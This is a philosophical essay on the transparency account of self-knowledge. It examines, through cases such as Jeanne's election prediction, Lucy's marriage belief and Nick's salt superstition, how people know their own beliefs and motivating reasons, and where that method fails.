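Blackwood says that if knowledge is justified true belief about one's own mental states, then in the ordinary cases "knowledge is not on the table". He also argues that people don't need such knowledge to be rational. Someone who finds a hole in a bag of rice and droppings on the shelf might conclude that she has a mouse. She could also reflect that she believes there is a hole and droppings, and that these beliefs justify believing in the mouse. But, as David Owens points out, the hole and the droppings have already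 convinced her, so the further judgement adds nothing. Besides, if her beliefs were rational only because a higher level of judgement supervised them, that level would need supervising too, and so on without end.

This is a good argument against the idea that rational people must constantly monitor their beliefs, but it doesn't show that people lack beliefs about what they believe. In the supermarket, Keeling could have thought, "Lizzy expects rain and I expect sun, so we disagree." To reach this conclusion, she has to treat her own expectation as a fact, just as she treats Lizzy's, and that requires a belief about what she herself believes. It would be odd to say that she had evidence for her belief about Lizzy but was only guessing about herself. Blackwood has explained why Lizzy should take Keeling's word for what Keeling believes, but he hasn't explained how Keeling knows it, as she apparently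 does.

### A modest reading of Evans

The puzzle of transparency arises because considering the world seems a poor basis for a conclusion about oneself. On a modest reading, Evans never offered it as a basis. He observed that a person who answers the question of whether there will be a war thereby comes to know what she believes about it, but he didn't claim that she derives this knowledge from anything. She knows what she believes *in* judging that there will be a war, not *on the basis of* having judged it. Evans wrote so little on the subject that it is hard to tell whether he meant only this.

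The idea is familiar from other things people do on purpose. Someone trying to remember when David Hume was born may say "1711". He didn't know beforehand that he would say this, so he has learned something about what he believes. He meant to say when Hume was born and knew what he was doing as he did it, so he didn't learn about his belief by observing himself and drawing a conclusion, as a listener would. Peacocke relies on the same feature of intentional action, but she also sets out conditions that warrant the self-ascription, whereas a modest reader thinks nothing further is required.

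Roessler defends this position against the demand for a basis. If someone asked his expert how it could make sense to answer a question about her psychology by thinking about international affairs, she might reply that she had taken it for a political interview, not a psychiatric assessment. The interviewer wanted her opinion on the war because it might help him form his own. Roessler also suggests that the expert's knowledge that she believes there will be a war explains why she is justified in believing that she does. Most philosophers start instead by asking what justifies her belief, and hope to show from this that it is knowledge.

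Roessler holds that knowledge of one's own beliefs comes from other abilities, above all the ability to express those beliefs by making judgements. This is his reply to the objection that he simply assumes the knowledge he was supposed to explain. It also lets him answer Boghossian, who thought that only a difference in evidence could explain why people sometimes fail to know their own minds. A strong wish not to think about a belief, or a disordered state of mind, may stop a person from expressing it. In 1711 the Earl of Shaftesbury described a man who murmurs to himself, almost inaudibly, that a funeral for his uncle would be splendid. This man doesn't lack evidence, but he is reluctant to say the thought out loud, as he would need to do to know his own mind.

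Roessler's account of failure is convincing, but someone who is failing may not be able to tell. She judges that her brother is trustworthy, feels sure that she believes it, and doesn't notice that she has not fully managed to say what she thinks. Even if she can't distinguish this case from the ordinary one, I think she can still know what she believes in the ordinary one, just as someone who might be taken in by a wax apple can still see that a real apple is in front of her. But the comparison with seeing reassures only those who already accept that people have this ability to know what they believe. The modest reading gives no independent reason to trust it.

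### From beliefs to reasons

Roessler extends his account to reasons. He argues that anyone who makes a judgement is open to questions such as "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe that?", and that someone who has fully mastered judging can answer them. The ability to have beliefs therefore brings with it the ability to know both one's beliefs and one's reasons. Boyle can say something similar. If Jeanne's belief about the presidency rests on the Paris result, she may be implicitly aware of this in holding the belief, and her answer to "Why?" makes that awareness explicit. This fits his remark about the person who reasons "P, so Q". Both philosophers still have to explain how someone can answer "Why?" readily and wrongly. Roessler would have to find something that was interfering with the person's ability to know their reasons.

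Moran's account only partly explains how we know our own reasons. He thinks that the forces at work in a person's mind are an empirical matter, but that what she counts as a reason is up to her. Jeanne can therefore decide that the Paris result counts, for her, as a reason to expect a Socialist president. But whether it sustains her belief seems to be a fact about the forces at work in her mind, and she can't make it sustain the belief just by deciding that it is relevant.

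An expressive account has the same gap. When Jeanne says "My reason is that they won Paris", she may be expressing her view that the Paris result supports her prediction. If she is sincere, she holds that view, but the result may still not be her reason. So sincerity doesn't guarantee that a statement of reasons is true, although it did guarantee this for statements of belief.

Peacocke states three conditions under which her method would work for states other than belief. Some mental act must be sufficient for being in the state, the person must be aware of performing that sort of act, and having the concept of the state must entitle her to apply it when she does. Peacocke thinks that intention is a promising candidate, because deciding to leave is enough for intending to leave. But judging that the Paris result is a good reason is not enough for believing something *because* of the Paris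 result. Drawing the inference might be enough. If Jeanne reasons "They won Paris, so they will win the presidency", and comes to believe the conclusion this way, then her belief rests on the Paris result at that moment, and she knows what she is doing as she does it. But if she has expected a Socialist victory for months, going through the reasoning now may only add a second support to a belief that already rested on the polls.

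## Which of our beliefs does the procedure miss or change?

When Jeanne goes through her reasons again, she may arrive at a reason she didn't have before. Something similar can happen with beliefs. Suppose a colleague asks a woman who hasn't thought about the weather all day whether she believes it is raining. She looks out of the window, sees rain, and says, "Yes, I believe it is raining." This is true when she says it, but she had no such belief when her colleague asked. Gertler argues that the transparency method therefore doesn't explain how people know the beliefs they already have.

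Gertler compares Byrne's rule with a rule about toes: "If you're wiggling your toes, believe that your toes are now wiggling." To follow it, a person tries to wiggle her toes and, if she can, believes that they are wiggling. She will be right, but she won't have found out whether they were wiggling before she tried. Similarly, the woman at the window has answered a question about her opinion by forming one. Gertler thinks an account of privileged access should explain why people normally avoid this. If someone doesn't believe something and wonders whether she does, she shouldn't conclude a moment later that she does, but Byrne's rule allows her to.

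### A belief that changes before the answer

Gertler has another example, loosely based on studies by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, in which a woman called Lucy already has a belief when someone asks about it:

1. Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, and her evidence as a whole supports this.
2. A friend asks what she believes the future holds for the two of them.
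3. Lucy thinks about Schroeder. She happens to be worried about money, so what comes to mind is that he is obsessed with playing the piano and has poor financial prospects.
4. She concludes that he wouldn't make a suitable husband, and answers, "I doubt we'll ever marry."

Lucy's old belief may have survived, so that next week she is saving for a wedding as before. In that case, she gave her friend a false answer about her lasting belief. But if thinking about Schroeder's prospects changed her mind, she gave a true answer about a belief she had only just formed. Wilson and Kraft found that people who explain why they feel as they do about a partner often shift their feelings towards the reasons they mention, and that they tend to mention reasons that are easy to put into words. Gertler extends this result from feelings to beliefs. If she is right to do so, Lucy may not be able to tell whether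 her old belief survived or she changed her mind.

People can lower the risk of forming a new belief by not looking for new evidence. Most adults would say they believe there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have ever considered the matter. They can answer almost at once from things they already know, such as that nobody lives there. Gertler calls this an implicit dispositional belief, meaning that the person has never considered the question but would quickly say yes without new evidence. She accepts that thinking about the moon can reveal such a belief, provided people use only the evidence they already have.

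But Gertler thinks that someone who restricts herself in this way is really looking inward. She imagines a diner facing a mirrored wall, whose companion asks whether he can see, in the mirror, who is sitting behind him. He is interested in someone behind him, but he has to look ahead, because he couldn't answer the question by turning round. Similarly, a person who wants to know whether she *already* believed it was raining mustn't look out of the window. Yet Evans said he would use whatever procedure he had for finding out whether p, and people usually find out whether it's raining by looking out of the window.

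Evans's formula is therefore too broad, but it is less clear that the restricted method involves looking inward in any sense that he wanted to avoid. Someone who remembers that nobody lives on the moon is thinking about the moon, just as someone who remembers Wilde's grave is thinking about Wilde. Gertler says that the person remembering must be able to tell stored information from new information, but it is usually enough for them to answer without checking.

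A more serious difficulty is that people can change their minds without any new evidence. If someone asks a woman whether she believes that 391 is prime, she might work out that it is 17 times 23 and conclude that it isn't. She has used only arithmetic she already knew, but it would be odd to say that she had believed all along that 391 isn't prime. Gertler allows that the difference between having an implicit belief and merely being ready to form one may be a matter of degree. If so, it will sometimes be unclear whether a person has discovered a belief she already had or formed a new one.

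### When the reasons leave the matter open

People sometimes know their own attitudes even when the reasons don't settle what those attitudes should be. Way (2007) uses such cases in *Self-knowledge and the Limits of Transparency* to argue against Moran's claim that transparency is the fundamental feature of self-knowledge. He begins with a man who intends to have another drink while knowing that he shouldn't. If this man worked out what he intends by asking what *to* intend, he would get the wrong answer. Moran responds that people don't speak with first-person authority about attitudes like this. Way is not convinced, but he thinks his argument doesn't depend on the dispute, because the same problem arises for perfectly rational people.

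As Way describes the transparency method, a person asks whether to have a certain attitude, and if she concludes that it is the one to have, she judges that she has it. He argues that this works in general only if reasons never merely permit an attitude, so that, given a set of reasons bearing on an attitude, a person either ought to have it or ought not to have it. He calls this assumption "uniqueness".

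The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the counterexample for intentions. He has to drive to San Francisco, and route 101 and route 208 are equally fast and equally attractive. He decides on the 101 and immediately knows that he intends to take it. But he can't have learned this by considering whether to take the 101, since anything he says in its favour applies equally to the 208. If he asks which road he *ought* to take, he gets no answer. If he relaxes the method and ascribes to himself any intention he has sufficient reason to form, he will conclude that he intends to take both roads, which is false. Way thinks such cases are very common. People also choose between options that can't be compared, or settle for something good enough when something better is available.

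This objection is more damaging to Moran's version of the method than to Child's. When Bratman asks himself "Which road am I going to take?", he can answer "the 101" because he has decided to take it, even though the reasons didn't favour it. But suppose he decided yesterday and now reopens the question by comparing the two roads. Nothing about them will make him choose the 101 again, and he may well pick the 208. His answer would then be right about a new intention that has replaced the old one. To report yesterday's intention, he has to remember what he decided.

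Parallel cases are harder to find for belief. Someone who has equal reason to think that the number of students on campus is odd and that it is even should rationally suspend judgement rather than pick one. When she considers the matter, she then correctly concludes that she believes neither. Still, Way thinks it would be surprising if evidence never permitted a belief without requiring it. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it fits well enough with the person's other beliefs, and suspending judgement might fit equally well. Others hold that a person may keep a belief until she has reason to give it up.

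If they are right, two detectives could go through the same file and reasonably reach different attitudes, one believing that the suspect is guilty and the other suspending judgement. The first detective can't discover her belief by asking what the evidence requires her to believe, since it doesn't require her to believe anything. But she can ask whether the suspect is guilty and answer "yes", which is all she needs to do to follow Child's procedure.

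Germein (2012), in *Two objections to Moran's transparency account*, defends Moran by arguing that Way doesn't fully consider the difference between ordinary self-knowledge and self-knowledge based on evidence, which correspond to Moran's deliberative and theoretical stances. On this defence, a person can have ordinary self-knowledge of an irrational attitude, as long as he attends to its object and avows the attitude from the deliberative stance. Someone who intends to have a drink he knows he shouldn't have could therefore still know his intention in the ordinary way. The defence also suits Bratman, who avows his intention while making up his mind. But he can't learn which of two equally good roads he intends to take just by attending to them, so his decision has to play a larger part than his reasons do.

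### Beliefs with bad, forgotten or no reasons

Moran describes transparency in several ways, some of which mention reasons and some of which don't. Kloosterboer (2019), in *Attitude and Commitment*, finds three different requirements in his descriptions, in a chapter she wrote with René van Woudenberg. To learn whether she believes that p, a person might have to:

- answer the question of whether p is true;
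- consider reasons in favour of p;
- refer to reasons that would justify her answer.

A reason can favour a conclusion without justifying belief in it. If a team played well last week, that is some reason to think it will play well next week, but perhaps not enough to justify believing it will.

Kloosterboer tests these requirements against Moran's view of alienated beliefs. She defines a belief as alienated if it persists whatever the person thinks of it and the person can't make sense of having it. Moran counts repressed and delusional beliefs as alienated. As she reads him, people can know all their beliefs by the transparency method except alienated ones. So the right requirement should rule out all alienated beliefs and no others.

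Jane, for example, has an alienated, obsessive belief that she will fail an exam. She knows that she has prepared carefully and that she did very well when she prepared like this before. She can think of no reason why she should fail, but the belief sits in her mind "like a stone". Elisabeth believes that her husband will come home. The Nazis deported him, and in 1949 she still expects him because other men have returned long after the war. This is a poor reason, given all the evidence that he won't, but it is her reason and her belief makes sense to her, so it isn't alienated.

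Other people in Kloosterboer's examples have respectable beliefs but don't have the usual reasons in mind. Someone who studied the greenhouse effect years ago can say, without going over the evidence, that she believes in it. Rik believes that everything is identical to itself, and there is nothing more obvious he could use to argue for this. Geraldine believes she isn't a brain in a vat, though a sceptic would say her experiences don't justify ruling this out. Casimir once proved that the square root of 2 is not a fraction but has forgotten the proof. Agnes believes Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians say it is true.

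According to Kloosterboer, they can learn what they believe in the following ways:

| Whose belief | By answering whether it is true | By considering reasons in favour | By referring to reasons that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane (obsessive) | Yes | No | No |
| Elisabeth (poor reason) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Believer in the greenhouse effect (long-standing) | Yes | No | No |
| Rik (basic) | Yes | No | No |
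| Geraldine (against scepticism) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Casimir (forgotten proof) | Yes | If remembering that he had a proof counts | If remembering that he had a proof counts |
| Agnes (testimony) | Yes | If other people's word counts | If other people's word counts |

A "no" can mean different things. Jane's reasons would lead her to conclude that she will pass, but she would be wrong to say she believes it. Rik would get no answer because he has no reasons to consider. Strictly, Elisabeth would get no answer either, because her reason does not really justify her belief, but in practice she would give that reason and be right about what she believes. The believer in the greenhouse effect could reach the right answer by reviewing the evidence, but nobody does this when asked for a long-held opinion. If she did, she might change her mind and report a new belief.

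Child's procedure requires only that the person answer whether the thing is true, and it works in every row of the table. Kloosterboer sees this as a drawback because it works even for Jane. When Jane asks herself whether she will fail, she can't help answering "yes", so she correctly says that she believes she will. If the transparency method is supposed to distinguish alienated beliefs from others, it should not have worked for her. But Child wants to explain how people know what they believe, and Jane does know what she believes. Considering what good reasons there are to expect failure would not tell her *why* she believes she will fail, but that is a separate question.

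Kloosterboer thinks that defenders of transparency can't accept this simple version without giving up transparency's connection with deliberation. They could instead keep a requirement about reasons and accept that large classes of ordinary beliefs are alienated, or revise the claim that the method works only when a belief isn't alienated. Revising the claim seems best, since it would be strange to call Rik alienated from his belief that everything is identical to itself just because he has never needed an argument for it.

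### Opposed beliefs and missing beliefs

In Gertler's example, Nick's family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck unless he immediately throws a pinch over his shoulder. As an adult, he knows that this is a superstition, but whenever he spills salt he has a sense of doom and feels compelled to throw the pinch. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills salt on purpose and leaves it there. If someone asks Nick whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck, and he considers the evidence about salt, he will say that it doesn't and that he believes it is harmless.

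Gertler thinks that a person can have a dispositional belief in more than one way. Someone believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark if she once accepted this, stored it in memory and can easily recall it. Someone believes that spilling salt brings bad luck if she tries not to spill it when she wants to avoid bad luck, and is afraid when she does. Nick meets the memory conditions for believing that spilling salt is harmless and the action and fear conditions for believing that it is dangerous, so Gertler concludes that he may well hold both beliefs.

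If so, Nick is right about himself when he says "I believe that spilling salt is harmless." But if he adds "and I don't believe that it brings bad luck", he is wrong. Most people can safely infer the second statement from the first, because they don't hold opposed beliefs about the same thing. Nick can't, and he will never discover this by considering the facts about salt.

Nick can discover the superstition in another way. Gertler suggests that he imagine grains of salt falling from a shaker in his hand, much as Katherine did something similar beside the crib. He feels foreboding and an urge to throw a pinch, and concludes, "I guess I still believe that spilling salt brings bad luck." Like Kate when she repeats what her therapist told her, he can then say without absurdity, "Spilling salt doesn't bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." Moran would say that Nick is estranged from this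 belief, and that no further evidence about himself would restore his authority to speak for it. Gertler agrees that Nick is estranged in Moran's sense, but points out that he still knows what he believes, and that recognising the superstition may help him get rid of it.

Nick and Jane are both estranged from a belief, but only Jane finds hers by answering a question about the world. Her obsession controls what she says when she asks herself about the exam, while Nick's superstition affects what he does with salt but not what he says about it. So the transparency method can reveal some beliefs a person is estranged from and miss others.

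Some philosophers would deny that Nick has a superstitious belief. Tamar Gendler calls attitudes like his "aliefs", because they persist whatever the evidence. If she is right, the method hasn't missed a belief. Gertler considers the disagreement mostly verbal, and replies that people often keep beliefs after they find out that they have no good grounds for them. In an example from Eric Funkhouser, a young American believes that only Christianity leads to paradise, although he realises that he would have believed the same of Islam if he had grown up in Iran. His belief is stubborn, but his case differs from Nick's because he would presumably still answer "yes" if asked whether only Christianity leads to paradise, and so would get his own belief right.

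Gertler also appeals to tests by Mahzarin Banaji and others, which suggest that nearly everyone has hidden biases, including people who say their attitudes are neutral. Gertler counts these biases as beliefs because they influence what people intend and do. That influence doesn't seem to be enough, since a person could readily associate men with careers, and even act on the association, without thinking that women care less about their careers. How many beliefs the method misses depends a good deal on what we count as a belief.

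Self-deception can look like Nick's case, but it needn't involve two beliefs. Suppose a man sincerely says that his drinking is under control. He has turned down an offer of help because he thinks he doesn't need it, and he is planning a long driving holiday. He also hides bottles from his wife and avoids his doctor. Part of his behaviour fits what he says and part fits the opposite, so it is reasonable to say that he, like Nick, holds two opposed beliefs. His self-ascription is true but leaves one of them out.

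Suppose another man says the same thing with equal sincerity, but nothing else he does fits it. He refuses any job that involves driving, has asked his sister to look after the children at weekends, and wouldn't be surprised if his doctor told him to stop drinking. When he asks himself whether his drinking is under control, he answers "yes" and concludes that he believes it is. His conclusion is false if it is about a lasting belief, because he doesn't have one. Peacocke might say that he believes it while he is judging it, in which case he is right about a belief that lasts only a moment.

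### How a fallible method can still give knowledge

Child allows that people can be wrong about their own beliefs, and a defender of his model has to explain how they can still know what they believe. One reply is that many apparent mistakes are not mistakes. Nick and the man planning his holiday do have the beliefs they ascribe to themselves, and are mistaken only if they also deny having the opposite beliefs. This reply doesn't cover the man who lacks the belief he avows, or Lucy if she still expects to marry Schroeder.

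A defender could accept that these people are wrong but reply, as Shimamura does, that such errors are exceptional. This is plausible for beliefs about where Wilde died or the capital of Denmark, since hardly anyone has a motive to deceive himself about them, but less plausible for beliefs about one's marriage or drinking. People already treat these subjects differently. Lucy's friend would take her word about what she believes about Denmark, but might reasonably wait a week before taking her word about Schroeder. First-person authority could then be strong on some subjects and weak on others, which is easy to miss if we say only that people are usually right.

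The remaining reply, which draws on Roessler's account of failure, is that people know what they believe when nothing interferes. On a day when Lucy isn't worried about money, her long-standing belief that she and Schroeder will marry may lead her to say so, and she then knows what she believes. But to find out whether her worries are affecting her answer, she would have to ask the question again when she is calmer, or notice whether she is still saving for the wedding.

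## When is a reason you judge good not the reason that moved you?

Someone can be right about what she believes and still be wrong about why she believes it. Suppose Jeanne knows that the Socialists won Paris and that a national poll puts their candidate well ahead. She thinks either fact alone would justify expecting a Socialist president. She has just heard about Paris on the radio when her friend asks why she expects one, so she says her reason is that the Socialists won Paris.

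Suppose officials then find that they miscounted the votes and the Socialists lost Paris. The news surprises Jeanne, but she remains just as sure that a Socialist will become president. If the polling company had withdrawn its poll instead, she would have given up her prediction, even though the Paris result would still have supported it. Her belief therefore rests on the poll and not on the Paris result, although she sincerely judged that result to be a good reason for it.

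In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh defines a motivating reason by two requirements much like the taking and causal conditions that Keeling accepts. Jeanne represents the Paris result as a normative reason, but representing it that way doesn't explain, "in the right way", why she expects a Socialist president.

Jeanne judges the evidence about elections sensibly but is wrong about her own reason. In one of Singh's examples, Koah decides to fight a mountain lion because mountain lions are dangerous, which is no reason to fight one. If he asked himself what good reason there was to fight it, he would mention the danger, and he would be right about his own reason.

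On Child's account, Jeanne's answer should usually be true, because someone who believes that the Paris result is a good reason is disposed to reason from it, and her belief about the presidency then rests on it. This can fail in two ways. She may believe that the result is a good reason without being disposed to reason from it, as seems to be the case if giving up the poll would lead her to give up her prediction. Or she may have the disposition although it plays no part in the belief she now holds, just as a dog disposed to bark at postmen may on this occasion be barking at a cat.

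### How often would she be right?

Suppose Jeanne judges four considerations to be good reasons for expecting a Socialist victory: the Paris result, the poll, the state of the economy and a scandal in the rival party. Only the poll and the economy sustain her belief. If she named one of the four at random, she would be right half the time. If she named two at random, she would pick both of the right ones one time in six. If she listed all four, she would leave nothing out, but half her list would be wrong.

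People don't choose their answers at random, though. In defence, Keeling argues that the considerations that come to mind tend to be the ones that already move us. If the poll and the economy are each three times as likely to come to Jeanne's mind first as the Paris result or the scandal, she will be right three times out of four. If those odds are reversed, she will be right only one time in four. These figures are invented, but they show how much her accuracy depends on Keeling's claim, which she can't check by thinking about elections.

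It has some merit. If Jeanne relies on the poll, she has probably been watching for new polls, so this one should come to mind easily. But other things also affect what comes to mind, such as what was on the radio or, in Lucy's case, worries about money. And some considerations are more flattering to mention than others.

Keeling points out that a person's reason can be very general, which makes mistakes about it less common. Someone may believe a vase is valuable because it looks valuable, not because of any particular feature. If she gives that as her reason, she is right. Similarly, Jeanne could say that the Socialists are doing well at the moment, which covers both Paris and the poll. She would be more likely to be right about her reason, but her friend would learn less.

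The method works best when someone sees only one good reason. In the supermarket, the clouds were Keeling's only evidence, so if her belief rested on anything she considered a good reason, it rested on them. Examples like this make the method look very reliable, but they leave out Jeanne's difficulty of identifying which of several good reasons was hers.

### Are these really mistakes about belief?

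Child suggests that people who are wrong about their reasons are really wrong about what they believe. This explains some cases well. Suppose Pierre says he believes his wife is working late, and that his reason is that she told him so. But he doesn't take her word for anything else. When she says she is having dinner with her sister, he rings the restaurant. He believes she is at work tonight because he can't bear to think she is anywhere else. When he asks himself what good reason there is to believe it, he answers that she said so, but he doesn't really believe that this is a good reason. He has made the same sort of mistake as the man who sincerely says his drinking is under control when nothing else he does fits this.

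A donation can be harder to explain in this way. Suppose a woman gives a thousand pounds to a hospital and says she did so because it needs a new scanner. In fact she gave because the hospital prints donors' names in the local paper, and she would not have given anonymously. Child could say that she doesn't really believe the hospital's need is a good reason to give. But she may show every other sign of believing it, such as arguing with a neighbour who thinks the scanner is a waste of money and feeling guilty in years when she gives nothing. It seems more accurate to say that she believes the hospital's need is a good reason but isn't moved by it. People often recognise good reasons to exercise or ring their parents without acting on them.

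Child might reply that believing something to be a good reason partly consists in being disposed to act on it. The donor would then lack the belief, and her mistake would be about belief after all. This would change the step at which her answer goes wrong, but it wouldn't make the procedure any more reliable. If the belief requires more than a sincere judgement, the judgement is weaker evidence that she has the belief.

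The reply also doesn't cover the woman who has two good reasons to leave a room, an order to leave and a train to catch, but leaves only because of the train. Either reason would normally make her leave. If she says she is leaving because of the order, she is wrong about her reason but not about what she believes, so not all errors about reasons are errors about belief.

### What it takes to know your reason

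Keeling has to deal with the same gap, since she too thinks that a person's reason must be a cause of what she believes or does. Her account has attracted a detailed reply from Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, who begins by setting out what it requires. Sally believes that it will rain, and her reason is that there are grey clouds. She knows this in a distinctively first-personal way only if:

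1. she believes that there are grey clouds;
2. this belief causally sustains her belief that it will rain;
3. she is disposed to take the clouds to be a good reason for believing that it will rain;
4. she has justification, not derived from an inference, for believing that her belief about the clouds sustains her belief about the rain;
5. her belief about what sustains it is well grounded, so that it makes sense to her to ascribe this reason to herself.

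If Jeanne says her reason is the Paris result, she fails the second condition, since that result doesn't sustain her belief. Suppose instead that the radio had been off and she had named the poll. She would have been right, but she would have reached her answer in the same way, by asking what good reasons there were and reporting what came to mind. She could easily have been wrong, so it is doubtful whether she would have known her reason even then.

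Kinakin, following Byrne, separates two sides of privileged access. One is having a way of knowing that nobody else has, which they call *peculiar* access, and the other is being less likely to be wrong. Only Jeanne can find out her reason by considering what good reasons there are to expect a Socialist victory. If her brother did the same, he would learn only what he himself thinks. But if he has noticed her checking the polls every morning, he may know her reason better than she does.

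To meet all five conditions, Keeling needs more than the claim that the right considerations tend to come to mind. That claim, if true, would make the method reliable, but she thinks that ascribing a reason to oneself must also be sensible from one's own point of view. A person who found the words "because of the clouds" popping into her head, and was usually right, would not meet this further requirement.

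### Awareness of one's own judgement

To supply what is missing, Keeling appeals, as Peacocke does, to people's awareness of what they are doing, which she calls agent's awareness. When Sally considers why she should expect rain and judges that the clouds are a good reason, she is aware of making this judgement. The judgement also partly makes the clouds her reason, since on Keeling's view a person's reason must be something she takes to be a good reason. Keeling argues that this awareness entitles Sally to say, without inference, that the clouds are her reason.

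Kinakin objects that Sally is aware only of judging that the clouds are a good reason. Keeling has not shown that she is also aware that the clouds cause her to expect rain, and the fourth condition requires her to be justified in believing that they do. At best, Kinakin says, people can use the method to learn what they judge to be good reasons, but not whether those judgements affect what they believe.

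Jeanne's case supports his objection. She can judge that the Paris result and the poll are both good reasons, and be equally aware of making each judgement. But she may not be able to tell from that awareness that only the poll matters to her belief. By judging that the Paris result is a good reason, she meets one requirement for its being her reason, but she can fail to meet the other without noticing.

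Keeling's answer is more convincing when Jeanne gains a new reason by making the judgement, as she can if she had only a vague expectation before her friend asked. She is then aware of the act that makes it her reason. It is much less clear how she could learn what has sustained her belief for months from being aware of a judgement she makes now.

Keeling allows that a philosopher could accept her method but justify it differently, for instance by following Burge and saying that people are entitled to rely on it. Jeanne would then not have to be aware of what sustains her belief. But we would still want to know why she is entitled to a method that gives her the wrong answer whenever the wrong reason happens to come to mind.

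### What does someone who asks "why?" want to know?

Keeling also argues that people don't learn their reasons by inference. The inference she has in mind is one that anybody could make about Sally. A standard reason for believing that it will rain is that there are grey clouds, and Sally is a standard thinker, so the clouds are her reason. Keeling's argument that Sally doesn't reason like this about herself, which she calls the dual role argument, runs as follows:

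1. Someone who asks "Why do you believe that?" wants both an explanation and a justification.
2. A person who used inference to answer would not be taking the question seriously.
3. People do take it seriously.
4. So people do not use inference to answer it.

Keeling supports the first premise by pointing out that people argue with the reasons others give them. When Keeling said the clouds looked fine, Lizzy told her about the forecast, as if Keeling had been defending her belief as well as explaining it. It would also be odd for Sally to say that she expects rain "because the perceptual mechanism detected patterns in the sky". Keeling thinks this sounds odd because it explains Sally's belief without justifying it. She defends the second premise by saying that someone who considers only evidence about what her reasons are does not consider whether they are good.

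Kinakin doubts that inference has to leave out justification. Sally would start from the premise that grey clouds are a standard reason for expecting rain, and he says that in accepting it she would already be treating them as a point in favour of expecting rain. He is only partly right, because a standard reason may be a bad one. In a village where everybody consults horoscopes, Sally could accept that they are a standard reason for expecting rain while thinking them worthless. But she could add the premise that grey clouds are a good reason, and Keeling doesn't explain why this would stop her from making an inference.

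According to Kinakin, even Sally's answer about the perceptual mechanism may justify her belief. We could ask her what patterns the mechanism detected and learn that she had seen grey clouds. We could also challenge her answer by reminding her that she recently took a psychedelic drug and shouldn't trust her eyes. Perhaps her answer sounds odd only because people don't usually talk that way about the weather.

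His best example is of someone watching a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails. She says, "There goes a proton", and when asked why she believes this, she replies at once, without going through any reasoning, that she can see the vapour trail. But the trail justifies her belief only because of other things she believes about vapour trails and protons, so her justification is inferential. Similarly, people's knowledge of their reasons may depend on inference even when they can say immediately why they believe something.

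The argument also raises a problem for Keeling's own method. If someone who asks "why?" wants an explanation, a person who considers only the good reasons for a belief may answer only half the question. For example, Jeanne gave her friend a good justification for expecting a Socialist president but a false explanation of why she expected one.

Kinakin sketches a mixed alternative in which people might know without inference how they would justify a belief, but have to infer whether this justification also explains why they hold it. They usually skip the inference because they and their listeners care more about the justification, which would help to explain why people are often wrong about the causes of their beliefs. This account fits Jeanne's case, since she has several good reasons and needs some way to tell which of them matters. It fits Keeling's conversation in the supermarket less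 well, because she had only the clouds to go on, and it seems strange that she would have needed a further inference to know why she expected sun.

### Can a reason move you without your being able to find out?

Jeanne could easily have named the poll. A harder question is whether someone could have a reason that she is in no position to know. Philosophers call a condition self-intimating, in one sense of the term, if anyone in it must be in a position to know that she is. Keeling claims in a thesis that our reasons are self-intimating in this sense, although some of our attitudes are not. In a later paper, Keeling argues for something slightly weaker. Necessarily, if a person believes something for a reason, and can reason and think about her own beliefs as most adults can, she is in a position to form a justified true belief about what her reason is.

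She need not have formed that belief yet, as long as she could form it by using a suitable method responsibly and nothing permanently prevents her from doing so. For example, Suki thinks a politician called Smith is awful because of four facts she read in an article. When someone asks her why, she remembers that he is racist, sexist and bad at foreign policy, but she cannot recall the fourth fact. Later she remembers that he is also incompetent. Keeling says that his incompetence was among Suki's reasons throughout, and that she was in a position to say so even while struggling to remember it.

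The argument for this claim has two premises. The first is that a person's reason for a belief makes it intelligible to her that she has that belief. The second is that it can do this only if she is in a position to say that it is her reason. Keeling supports the first premise with cases in which something is missing although the person recognises a good reason:

- Clara reads in the morning paper that the president is in town. She thinks the article is good evidence, but the news doesn't sink in, and she stays at home although she loves the president. In the afternoon she develops a reliable sixth sense, without knowing it, and this makes her believe that the president is in town. When a friend asks why she believes it, she has no idea.
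- Oscar has obsessive-compulsive disorder and always believes that tables are dirty. Today the table in front of him is covered in crumbs, and he recognises that this is a good reason to think it dirty. Because his medication has begun to work early, his belief about the crumbs even helps to sustain his belief about the table. But he assumes that the disorder has forced the belief on him, as usual.

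Keeling concludes that neither Clara nor Oscar believes for a reason. This is easy to accept for Clara, because her belief has no causal connection with the article. It is harder to accept for Oscar, because he judges the crumbs to be a good reason and they do help to sustain his belief. One could equally say that the crumbs are part of his reason and that he is wrong about what his reason is. If so, the example doesn't show that a reason must make a belief intelligible to the person who holds it.

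Clara's case raises a different problem, this time for Keeling's method. If she asked herself what good reasons there were to believe that the president was in town, she would think of the article. She could then conclude, "My reason is that I read it in the paper", which would be false. Keeling says that Clara can offer possible justifications but can't say why she has the belief, which seems right. But then she must be able to tell that the article isn't her reason, and she can't tell this by considering what good reasons there are.

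Eslami (2024), in *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, thinks that philosophers often define a person's motivating reason as whatever she took to count in favour of her action, which seems to make people infallible about their motivating reasons. Yet someone may think he is acting out of kindness when he is really acting out of fear. Or he may criticise a friend for a racist comment and think he did so because the comment was offensive, while others can see that he did so because of who made it.

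According to Eslami, these onlookers are correcting the man about his motivating reason. Attributing his reaction to pain from recent surgery would have been a different sort of explanation, and it might have excused him. We also blame people for acting on racist considerations that they can't always report. We wouldn't blame them in the same way if poison had caused their behavior, so Eslami thinks that motivating reasons must explain what they do.

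Eslami's view is closer to Keeling's than it looks. Keeling says only that we can find out the reasons we have, and accepts that we sometimes ascribe to ourselves reasons that we don't have. Eslami denies that people act on considerations "completely inaccessible" to them. So they could agree that Jeanne is in a position to recognise that the poll is her reason, even though she names the Paris result.

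Keeling and Eslami would probably disagree about the hospital donor if she had permanently repressed her wish to see her name in the newspaper. Keeling says that a person isn't in a position to ascribe a repressed motive to herself, so it isn't her reason, though it may still be one of the causes of what she does. Eslami could count the wish as her motivating reason as long as it was present to her "at some level", and her friends could then criticise her for acting on it.

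Eslami's view fits the way we judge people, since it would be strange if the donor could escape the charge of acting for a vain reason by hiding her vanity from herself more thoroughly. But he doesn't explain what it means for a consideration to be present to someone at some level. If the donor could recognise her wish with enough help, Keeling might say that nothing had permanently prevented her from doing so, and the two would disagree about very little.

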